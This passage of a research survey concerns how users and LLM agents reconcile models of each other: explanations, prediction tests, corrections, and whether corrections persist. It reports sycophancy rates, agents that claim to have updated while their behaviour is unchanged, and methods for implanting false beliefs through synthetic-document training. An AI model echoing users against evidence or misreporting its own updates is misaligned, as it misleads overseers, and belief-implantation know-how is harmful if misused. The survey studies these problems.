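An outside model counts as the agent's only if some part of the system computes the agent's actions from it or checks them against it before they run. Access alone is not enough, because an agent may not use the model. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models that process text and images try out actions in a simulation before acting. In the tasks that required actions, the simulation was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. Some models still used it in fewer than 1% of cases. Apart from the GPT-5 family, most did worse on average with the simulation than without it. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use such a tool better. Even then, a user would have to check that the agent had used it for the choice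 in question.

A model that only an examiner uses doesn't belong to the agent either. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), a hidden planning model determines whether each action is possible, and an impossible action ends the attempt. When agents had to act step by step, none succeeded in more than 40% of tasks. An examiner can use the model to explain why an action failed, but the agent chose the action without seeing the model.

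Some systems connect the two. In *GAVEL* (2026), which plans household tasks for robots, a language model writes a sequence of actions and an explicit model of the objects in the home simulates it. The system repairs the violations it can and returns the rest to the language model with a description of what went wrong. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) applies preconditions earlier, restricting the language model's output to actions that are possible in the current state. In such systems, a precondition explains why the user's alternative would not have run, even if the language model never considered it. The explanation is about the whole system, including the checker.

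*Agentic Cognitive Depth* describes a closer connection, in which the agent reads the relevant part of an explicit world model before each step, reasons with it, and writes back any changes. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) also considers explicit records of beliefs and goals promising because people could inspect them for inconsistencies. It cautions that guarantees that hold for a model may fail when the system misinterprets language or a tool has an unexpected effect. Somebody also has to write the model, and *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* notes that planning models generated by language models can look plausible and still be wrong.

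Suppose a company writes a model for the server agent. *Delete old logs* requires *logs closed*, and either *stop database* or *switch log file* will close them. The agent again proposes stopping the database, deleting the logs and restarting the database. The checker simulates the plan and approves it because every precondition holds. It would have rejected the user's plan, which was to delete the logs without closing them first, so the user has a sound explanation of why that plan would not have worked.

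They still have no explanation for why the agent stopped the database. If someone removes the precondition from the file, the checker will accept deletion alone, but the language model may keep proposing to stop the database, because the file was never its reason for doing so. The approved plan isn't optimal in the file either, since switching the log file avoids the downtime. Reconciliation requires a plan that is optimal in the agent's model, which a validity check doesn't ensure. The checker would also have to reject suboptimal plans, and to do that it would have to find an optimal plan itself, which would make it a classical planner.

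## Testing whether an explanation has changed the user's model

Suppose the server agent does stop the database because the logs are open, and the user reads this explanation. The explanation works if it changes $M^R_h$, the user's model of the agent. In classical planning, a program can check whether it has, because both models are files. A real user's model is as implicit as the agent's, and the user can't simply write it out. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021) recounts the design researcher Donald Norman's observation that people's mental models are incomplete and unstable and have no firm boundaries.

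### Learning what puzzles people

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* handles the missing model by learning from other users' reactions. In its main example, a warehouse robot carries boxes to a chute but sometimes detours to station 1, where it recharges its battery and where fragile boxes must go for inspection. A new employee who doesn't know this finds the detour puzzling.

The system has a list of messages about the robot's model, each with a cost. People read some of the messages, watch the robot, and label each step as explicable or not. A training example consists of one step (the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$), the set of messages $m$ that the person had read, and the person's label. From these examples, a decision tree, which is a classifier that works through a series of simple questions, learns a function $\hat{L}(s,a,s',m)$. Its value is 1 if a person would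 probably find the step explicable and 0 if not. To explain a sequence of steps, the system looks for the set of messages that minimises

$$C(m) + \alpha \sum_i \big(1 - \hat{L}(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}, m)\big)$$

Here $C(m)$ is the cost of the messages, the sum counts the steps that would still puzzle the user, and $\alpha$ sets how much each puzzling step matters.

The researchers recruited 45 people online and discarded the data from seven who found nothing puzzling before they had read any messages. For the other 38, the tree predicted labels with 93.5% accuracy in cross-validation, which tests a classifier on data left out of its training. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many steps people found puzzling, since a classifier that always answers "explicable" is also highly accurate if few steps puzzle anyone.

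A more informative prediction from the tree is that people would accept the detour after reading only that fragile boxes need inspection at station 1, since they could infer that this box is fragile. The shortest explanation calculated from written models would have been longer, because it would not have allowed for this inference.

The method assumes that a new user thinks like the earlier ones and that the order of the messages doesn't matter. It also measures only whether people find the robot's behaviour acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that the method doesn't require the messages to be true, and they call it troubling that generating explanations resembles generating lies. The system could tell people that the robot has to greet the staff at station 1, even if that were false, as long as the message led them to accept the detour.

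### Finding differences through dialogue

The agent can also learn about the user's model by talking to the user. *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) represents both models as logic programs that share a vocabulary, but neither the agent nor the user can see the other's program.

In their first example, block A is on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot plans to lift A off B, put A down, pick up B and stack it on A. The user's model lacks three preconditions:

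- the robot must be holding a block to stack it;
- a block must have nothing on top of it before the robot can pick it up;
- a block must be on another block before the robot can lift it off that block.

The robot presents its four-action plan, and the user replies that a single action, stacking B on A, would be enough. The robot tests this plan in its own model, finds that it fails, and explains that it must be holding B before it can stack it. The user adds this precondition to their model and proposes picking up B and then stacking it. The robot explains that it can't pick up B while A is on top. The user's best plan now also has four actions, so they accept the robot's plan.

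The user can accept the robot's plan, propose a better one, point out that a correction changes nothing in their model, or name the step at which they think the plan would fail. The robot uses the reply to choose its next corrections and tries small sets before large ones.

When the conversation ends, the user's model still lacks the third precondition. The robot can't detect this, because the remaining error doesn't affect the best plan for this task. Ho and Tran show that a task with three blocks would reveal the error, because the user would propose lifting a block off another block that it isn't on.

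On standard planning problems, the two sides reached agreement in one to seven rounds. But the user was a program that ran a planner after every correction and always answered truthfully, whereas a person may agree because they are tired of the conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model should build a picture of the user during the conversation, possibly as an organised record of what the user claims to understand or finds confusing. This would help the agent choose what to explain, but it would depend on users knowing what they have misunderstood.

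### Satisfaction, acceptance and prediction

After an explanation, the user may accept the plan, correctly predict what the agent will do in new cases, or say that they understand. Of these, only prediction tests whether their model is right.

Suppose the server agent explains that it stops the database because the database has the logs open. The user might conclude that the agent stops whatever program has the logs open, or that it always stops the database before deleting logs. Either belief makes the three-command plan look sensible, so the user would say they understand and let the agent proceed. The two beliefs lead to different expectations only on a server where the database doesn't have the logs open.

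Experiments confirm that users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation has changed their model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Each person saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance.

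Explanations sometimes made people's predictions worse. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a persuasive detail did not determine GPT-4's next answer. People did better when the explanation gave a criterion they could apply directly to the new question.

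### Counterfactual simulatability

An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict what the model would do with a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to measure this for explanations in ordinary language. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people there don't commonly eat pork. From this explanation, a reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said it was not.

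To measure this, another language model writes related questions, and people work out which answers the explanation implies. They skip any question that the explanation doesn't settle. If $Q$ is the set of remaining questions, $h(x)$ is the answer a person infers for question $x$, and $o(x)$ is the model's actual answer, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of questions in } Q \text{ with } h(x) = o(x)}{\text{number of questions in } Q}$$

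A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions in $Q$ are more varied. An explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question may be precise but not very useful.

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to give explanations that people like may not make the explanations any better for prediction.

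An agent's plan can take many forms, so nobody can be expected to predict it word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks whether the output contains the items that the explanation leads people to expect. For GPT-4 Turbo's explanations, precision was 81% to 89% on news summaries but 51% to 59% on medical suggestions. For the server agent, the user could predict whether the plan includes stopping the database, rather than the exact commands.

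High precision doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the reader might have predicted just as well without it. More recent studies therefore ask for predictions before and after the explanation, a design that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

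$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has removed a third of the errors. One study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each new case to be predicted differed from the original in at most two features. The models' explanations of their own answers removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors.

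For 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and hit four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women in the scenario swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. For the strongest models in each family, a model's own explanations removed 30% to 36% of errors, and the replacements removed 28% to 33%. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could supply, so a large gain doesn't show that the agent has reported its own reasons.

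Their predictors were language models, which may be poor substitutes for users. Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors, and explanations improved their accuracy by about 15 or 30 percentage points on average, depending on the predictor's strength. On a subset of the questions, explanations improved people's accuracy by two points, and the people and the language model made the same prediction only about 60% of the time.

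### How people form models of AI partners

People don't necessarily learn how an agent behaves just by working with it. Gero and colleagues studied this with WordBot, a program that gives one-word hints about a secret word for a human player to guess. Eighty-nine people played either five or ten rounds online and then answered questions about how WordBot worked. Those who played more rounds did not understand it any better.

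The half of the players who won more often had more accurate models of WordBot. The other half were more likely to believe that it remembered previous rounds, which it didn't, and that it adapted its hints to their wrong guesses, which it rarely did. The study can't show whether a better model helped people win or winning helped them form one.

Eleven other people played while thinking aloud. Some kept finding justifications for hints that made no sense, and others blamed WordBot for hints they had misunderstood. They often changed their minds when they saw the secret word, which suggests that it helps to commit to a prediction and then see the right answer.

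Knowing how a system works can also mislead people. WordBot had access to a database with plenty of information about Paris, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that descriptions of a language model also affect what users believe it can do. An administrator who thinks of the server agent as a colleague may assume it remembers last week's outage.

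### Scoring predictions of an agent that varies

A language-model agent may act differently each time it gets the same job. If the user predicts that it will stop the database and it does so in 14 of 20 runs, a test with a single run would have a 30% chance of marking the prediction wrong. Even someone who knew the agent's tendencies perfectly could not do better with a yes-or-no prediction. Mayne and colleagues estimate that this kind of variation limits the normalised gain to 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so variation explains only part of the shortfall.

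Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, handle variation by collecting 30 responses to every prompt. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves by at most 15. They leave out the cases in between.

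In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted which edits would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it could use activation oracles or either of two other tools for reading activations. A user with such tools may therefore predict the agent's behaviour no better than one who only reads the transcript.

For the server agent, the user can estimate how often it will stop the database, and the error can be the squared difference between the estimate and the actual rate, with both as fractions. Before reading the explanation, the user expects the agent simply to delete the logs on every server. The table compares this expectation with the two conclusions that they might draw from the explanation. (The numbers are invented.)

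| New server | Runs in which the agent stops the database | Estimate before the explanation | Estimate from "it stops whatever has the logs open" | Estimate from "it always stops the database first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database has the logs open | 14 of 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Nothing has the logs open | 2 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| A backup program has the logs open | 3 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average squared error | | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

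A user who concludes from the explanation that the agent always stops the database now accepts a plan they had objected to, but predicts the agent's behavior less accurately than before. Asking them about the server where the database has the logs open can't reveal this, because a user who concludes that the agent stops the database only when it has the logs open would make the same prediction there.

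Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often the agent stops the database, since 14 stops are compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 85%. Reading the transcripts of the six runs in which the agent didn't stop the database also helps. If it never checked which files were open in those runs, the user can improve their model by adding that the agent stops the database only after it has checked. If nothing separates the six runs from the other 14, the user can't do better than an estimate of about 70%.

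### Prediction without understanding

Someone could predict an agent's behaviour well without understanding it. An administrator who had watched the agent work on 50 servers might remember what it usually does without knowing why. Asking for predictions about familiar cases would not reveal this, but asking about a server where a backup program has the logs open probably would. To predict a wide range of unfamiliar cases correctly, the administrator needs to know the missing precondition or something that leads to the same predictions. The original definition of reconciliation is weaker, since it requires only that one plan is optimal in the user's model. Karvonen and colleagues likewise treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not as a description of the language model's internal computation.

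Still, the objection is partly right. The user may expect the agent to stop the database but think this prevents a crash, when the agent does it only to free disk space. Testing a server where deleting open logs is known to be safe but frees no space would separate these two reasons, though no set of cases can separate every possible reason. Predicting the agent also doesn't tell the user whether its plan is good, because people can learn to predict a mistake.

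A user can understand an explanation and still make a wrong prediction because they are mistaken about something else. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains that omnivores can use chopsticks and then denies that pigs can. Its answers are consistent if it believes that pigs aren't omnivores, and the reader's only error is not knowing about this other belief. It therefore helps to ask users for the reasons behind their predictions, as Hong and Roth did. For example, a user who expects the agent to stop the database on the server that has the backup program may believe that the program is part of the database. In that case, they have understood why the agent stops things and need a correction about the backup program.

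## Testing whether a correction has changed the agent

Sometimes the agent is wrong and the user corrects it. The server agent stops the database to close the old logs, but suppose the user knows that switching to a new log file would close them without the 12 minutes of downtime. The user explains this, and the agent replies that it has updated its understanding and will switch log files from now on.

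A correction is information that a user gives an agent to change what it takes to be true. It reverses the usual direction of model reconciliation. With a classical planner, someone would add *logs closed* to the model file as an effect of *switch log file*, and the planner would take it into account in every plan until someone removed it. A language-model agent has no such file, so the user has to find out whether the correction changed anything and, if so, what.

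### Three places for a correction

| Where the correction goes | What physically changes | How long it lasts | Which instances it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The text that the model receives as input | Until the conversation ends, or the software deletes or summarises that part | The instance in that conversation, and any copies made from it afterwards |
| Stored memory or instruction file | Text outside the model, which software adds to later contexts | Until someone edits or deletes it | Later instances whose software loads it |
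| Weights | The numbers that determine the model's output | Until someone trains the model again or replaces it | Every instance that runs on the changed weights |

A user's message goes only into the context. An agent started tomorrow with the same weights will not have access to it unless the software has saved it.

Some systems load a whole instruction file into every new context. Others search a store of memories for entries that look relevant, so the correction reaches an instance only if the search finds it. Either way, a stored correction works by becoming part of a later context. In terms of $M^R(w, c, q)$, a message changes one context $c$, a file changes many future contexts, and training changes the weights $w$.

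Most users can't change the weights, and they wouldn't want to for a fact about one server, because the change would also affect agents on other people's servers, including servers whose databases can't switch log files.

The agent's promise to switch the log file "from now on" can therefore hold at most for the rest of the conversation, unless something also writes the correction to a file.

### Agreement as evidence

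An agent may write "I have updated my understanding" simply because the user has just firmly corrected it. How strongly the sentence indicates a real change depends on how often agents also write it when their behaviour stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents write it after 95% of the corrections that change their later behaviour and after 80% of those that don't. Someone who thought a real change was 50% likely should raise that estimate to only 54% after reading the sentence.

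How readily models agree depends heavily on the kind of claim. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a neutral question. A scripted user then pushed a particular answer three times, more directly each time. If the question had a known answer, the user always pushed a wrong one. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model's last reply adopted the user's answer, excluding those where it gave that answer from the start.

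| What the user pushed | Adopted |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about a common or clinical fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

On the harder puzzles, the models gave in mostly when they couldn't find the answer themselves. They adopted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5% when they could solve the puzzle. In a repeat test with reasoning at its maximum, two of the models never adopted the user's answer on the harder puzzles, down from rates of 19.2% and 12.5%. The style of pressure made little difference, though simply repeating the claim worked slightly better than fallacious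 arguments or emotional appeals.

Current models therefore don't agree with everything. If the user told the server agent that Linux can't delete files, it would probably object. But it has no prior knowledge of this particular server, so unless it runs a command to check, it can only take the user's word. That is often sensible, since the user may know the server well, but it means the agent would probably have agreed just as readily if the user had been wrong.

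Other experiments produce very different rates. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, a 2026 study of models that process both images and text, a single plain statement from the user changed the answer in 57.91% of cases on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) explains why such rates are hard to interpret. A model changes its answer only if the user's influence is stronger than the model's commitment to that answer. A model that is weakly committed to its answers and one that users influence strongly can therefore change their answers equally often.

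It helps to separate the user's confidence from the user's evidence, as *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) does. Let $\pi$ be the model's distribution over answers, $Q$ the question, $C$ the evidence in the context and $P$ an assertion of authority. The model is pressure-independent if

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) = \pi(\cdot \mid \varnothing, C, Q)$$

so that adding the assertion makes no difference. A model that ignored everything would also satisfy this condition, so the paper separately requires the model to respond to the evidence in its context.

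The user can test both properties on copies of the server agent. One group of copies reads only that a senior administrator says the database needn't stop, a second reads the manual page for the switch command, and a third reads an equally confident claim that the database can't switch log files. If every copy says it has updated its understanding, the user can't tell from that whether the agent had a good reason to change its mind.

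### From agreement to action

An agent can accept a correction without acting on it. *SecondChance* (2026), which tests how agents recover from errors, reports this for several models. Even with a plan to follow, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs on one set of tasks and corrected it in none. Qwen3-4B acknowledged it in 67% and corrected it in 17%. Both are small models, and the gap may be narrower for stronger ones.

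A more capable agent may act on the correction but keep parts of the old plan. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a memo for a "review", which the assistant takes to mean a board meeting. When the user explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed, the assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the reassuring tone of a board presentation.

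To measure this, Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 55.4% to 45.7%. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as common in coding as in writing, perhaps because an early assumption shapes the structure of a program. The evidence is weaker because Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers, and because a model may give more weight to whatever it read last.

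The server agent could make the same kind of mistake. It might replace *stop database* with *switch log file* but still restart the database at the end and warn everyone about a 12-minute outage. Both steps make sense only if the database has stopped, and a user who checks only for the stop command will miss them. Having the agent discard its plan and make a new one from the corrected facts is safer. Lin and colleagues found that explicitly withdrawing the earlier interpretation reduced the traces it left, and the file-lock agents of Mouseli and Moayedi likewise had to reason again before a corrected fact had much effect.

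### Beliefs imposed by a prompt

An agent may not act on a belief stated in its prompt. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* using the trust game, a standard economics experiment. One player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending money pays off only if the second player returns more than the first sent.

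Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B) played the sender while role-playing 50 invented people, who differed in age, education, political views, personality and other traits. The researchers first asked each model how these traits affect trust, for example by having it rank age groups from most to least trusting. They then ranked the same groups by how much the model sent when it played people in them. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical.

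In a further experiment, the researchers added a ranking to the role-playing prompt, either the model's own or an altered version of it. The slightly altered rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's own, and the heavily altered ones 0.20.

| Ranking in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour compared with the model's stated ranking) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
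| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Reminding models of their own beliefs made the two Llama models act more consistently but Gemma less so. None of the models reliably followed the altered rankings. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that a prompt may not easily override what a model has already learned.

This evidence is limited. The models date from 2024 and were not trained to reason at length, and the researchers think such training might help. With only 50 people and a few groups per trait, small changes in the amounts sent could reorder a ranking. The imposed beliefs were about general tendencies, and each invented person had many other traits that could have led to a different decision. The server correction is about whether a command works, so it should affect the plan more directly, but the user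 still can't assume that the agent will act on the correction just because it is in the context.

In the study's games of several rounds, the models had to predict how much they would send later on. Their predictions mostly became less accurate as they looked further ahead, from one round to six. The agent's promise, "I will switch the log file from now on", is also a model's prediction about its own behaviour, with no end date.

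### Corrections kept in memory

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when software carries corrections over to later tasks. They went through 32 long transcripts of coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction. They used these to make 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent cleaned up after itself. They then gave six models the earlier corrections in different forms.

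| What the agent had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No corrections | 31.6% |
| Past corrections found by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules, in the context | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, in the context | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions, plus checks while the agent worked | 70.1% |

Agents given every rule still failed 45% of the checks, so search failures can't be the whole problem. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

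Zhou and colleagues later built TellOnce, a system that turns corrections into rules and checks. To test it, they let simulated users correct the agent during a set of learning tasks, then froze the stored rules and ran new tasks without corrections. On one benchmark, agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol violated 100% of the applicable preferences without memory, 93.0% with Mem0 and 39.2% with TellOnce.

These rules were mostly about how users like to work. An agent may understand such a preference and still neglect it, whereas ignoring a fact about the server can make a plan fail. The improvement also comes partly from checks that block an action or send the agent's work back for revision. If the server agent avoids stopping the database only because a checker rejects the command, the company has fixed the behaviour without changing what the agent takes to be true.

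### Facts implanted in the weights

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to measure whether a change has become a belief. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, which the models couldn't already have learned as true, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer turning down a contract, through subtle technical errors to gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, including some of its consequences.

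They compared three ways of implanting a fact:

- **Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to convince the model, and the researchers used the most effective one. This changes only the context.
- **Editing.** A method called AlphaEdit alters selected weights to replace one association with another, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. The researchers broke each description into single-sentence claims and edited those.
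- **Training on synthetic documents.** A language model wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true. The researchers then trained the target model on 40,000 of these and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They were looking for what they call belief depth, and they measured it in three ways. One test was whether the model used the fact in related problems. After implanting the claim about cakes, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Another model judged whether the answers fitted the false temperature or the true one.

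They also challenged the belief. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They asked it to find the error in a text that stated the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

Finally, they used probes to compare the model's internal representations of the implanted claims with those of ordinary true statements.

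| Method | Used in related problems | Withstood challenges | Looked true to an ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Editing | Rarely | Poorly | Poorly |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

With synthetic documents, the exceptions were mainly the least plausible facts. The models often defended the most plausible ones and tried to persuade their opponent. Letting a model reason longer made almost no difference, though the researchers tested only up to about 1,200 tokens. Larger models believed the implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones.

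A stricter test of the activations gave a less favourable result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a probe specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the falsehoods, but it failed on all the documents' false claims about events after the model's original training data and on three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probe succeeded, the model may have believed the claim, because the synthetic documents used more words that express surprise and the probe may have detected a trace of those words.

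These results show that passing one kind of test for a correction doesn't predict passing the others. Prompted models used the implanted fact in related problems and passed the ordinary probe, but often dropped the fact when challenged. Direct questions are especially uninformative. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well on direct questions as training on varied documents, but much worse on related problems. One model solved physics problems with the inverse cube law, then recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

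Training also changed the models' beliefs without giving them a good reason. The researchers added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The models still came to believe the more plausible claims. A correction trained into the weights may therefore last longer than one given in the context and depend less on evidence.

A deeply held belief isn't necessarily a good update. Slocum and colleagues want to know how firmly a belief took hold, so they count it as a success when a model keeps a false belief despite sound arguments against it. The server agent, by contrast, should give up its new belief if the switch command stops working. Models trained with their method also sometimes mentioned the implanted subject when it was irrelevant. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this problem, as did putting a marker at the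 start of each synthetic document.

### Which other beliefs should change

Testing a correction on related problems requires knowing which other beliefs it should change. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) sets out a test for this, with examples such as the claim that a viper is a vertebrate. A model that changes its answer about this claim should give the same new answer when the claim is reworded as "vipers are vertebrates". If it now answers that a viper is a vertebrate, it should also answer that a viper has a brain. Its answers on whether vipers are venomous and whether Chile is a country should not change. The venom question is the more demanding check, because an imprecise update is more likely to change other beliefs about vipers than beliefs about Chile.

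The models in that study were small, with about 100 million parameters, and gave consistent answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time. Changing several beliefs in a row was much harder than changing one, so if an agent receives corrections every week, a later correction may undo an earlier one.

The right answers are less obvious than the viper example suggests. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers point out that learning that a new species is a vertebrate should affect how likely we think it is to be venomous, though it is hard to say by how much. The earlier study correctly treated these properties as logically independent, since neither implies the other, but one can still be evidence about the other.

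Philosophers call the general problem belief revision and have not agreed on a solution. New information often leaves several possibilities open. Someone who learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. The right conclusion also depends on background beliefs, so two agents can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same fact. Working out every consequence also takes time that an agent could spend on its task.

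A failed test doesn't always show that the agent has failed to update. Suppose the user says that the main database can switch log files, and the agent still stops the reporting database before deleting its logs. This is a mistake if the agent knows that both run the same software. If it believes that the reporting database runs an older version, it may be right to be cautious.

Hase and colleagues avoided disputes about the right answer by building an artificial world in which they could calculate it. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on statements about invented facts with known connections. For example, a person's place of study affected their likely occupation. The researchers then trained the language model on one new fact at a time, and used a separate statistical model to calculate what a rational agent should believe after each change.

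The model learned the new fact every time. But when the new fact should have changed the answer to a related question, its accuracy on that question was 1%. For example, after learning that a person had gone to a different university, the model should have changed its answer for that person's most likely occupation from film producer to politician, but it didn't.

A model this small may be unable to draw such conclusions. Slocum and colleagues may also have got much better results because their synthetic documents stated many of the consequences, which left the model less to work out for itself. Stating the consequences would also help with the server agent. A user who wants it to apply the correction when it moves logs, as well as when it deletes them, should say so.

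### Testing the server agent

A test of the correction has to separate the effect of the new information from random variation, rewording and leftovers from earlier work. The user could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the claim and the instance.** The claim is that on this server, *switch log file* closes the old logs without stopping the database. The user saves the agent's context just before giving the correction and takes a snapshot of the server.
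2. **Record what the agent does without the correction.** The user runs 20 copies from the saved context.
3. **Give the correction and run 20 more copies.** They start from the same context and the same snapshot.
4. **Vary the wording.** The user rephrases both the correction and the job, in case the agent is reacting to a particular phrase.
5. **Test consequences and unrelated claims.** The user decides beforehand which jobs should change and which shouldn't, and leaves out any whose right answer is unclear. Each job gets its own copies, so that one test can't influence another.
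6. **Open a fresh session.** The user restores the snapshot and gives the same jobs to new instances that have not seen the correction.

The table shows how many times out of 20 the agent stops the database. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Job | Should the agent stop the database after the correction? | Before | After | New session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old logs to free disk space | No | 19 | 2 | 18 |
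| The same job, in a colleague's words | No | 18 | 3 | 19 |
| Move old logs to another disk | No | 17 | 6 | 17 |
| Install a new version of the database | Yes | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Delete old logs on a server whose database can't switch files | Yes | 19 | 9 | 19 |

The drop from 19 to 2 is far too large to be due to chance, and the two sets of copies differed only in whether they received the correction. But any message might have made the agent reconsider its plan. If 20 more copies receive an equally long message about something else and 19 still stop the database, then the content of the correction caused the drop.

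The correction also affects how the agent moves logs, though less reliably. It doesn't affect upgrades, which do require stopping the database. The last row shows a problem that the original job could not reveal. On a server where switching is impossible, the agent now stops the database in only 9 of 20 runs. In the other 11, it seems to have concluded that databases needn't stop for this kind of work. The user should restate the correction, including its limits, and repeat the test.

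In the new session, the agent stops the database about as often as it did before the correction, as expected, because the correction was only in the earlier context. Restoring the snapshot is essential because the first agent might have left behind a script with the switch command in it. If a new agent found the script and copied it, the agent would seem to remember the correction when it had only read a file.

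Suppose the user writes the correction in an instruction file, and new agents stop the database in 4 of 20 runs. When the user removes the file, new agents again stop it in 19 of 20 runs. The correction now lasts from one session to the next, but only because of the file.

Another test checks whether the correction lasts. The user gives the agent several hours of other work and then repeats the original job in the same session. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes assistants that accept a correction and later suggest something equally bad. Long contexts can also change a model's beliefs in other ways.

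The user can also make the switch command fail. If the command returns an error and the logs stay open, an agent that understood the correction should go back to stopping the database. An agent that keeps trying to switch the file, or deletes the logs while they are open, may have taken the correction as an order. The first five rows could not show whether the agent was following an order or acting on a belief about which actions close the logs.

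### Whether finite tests can verify a belief

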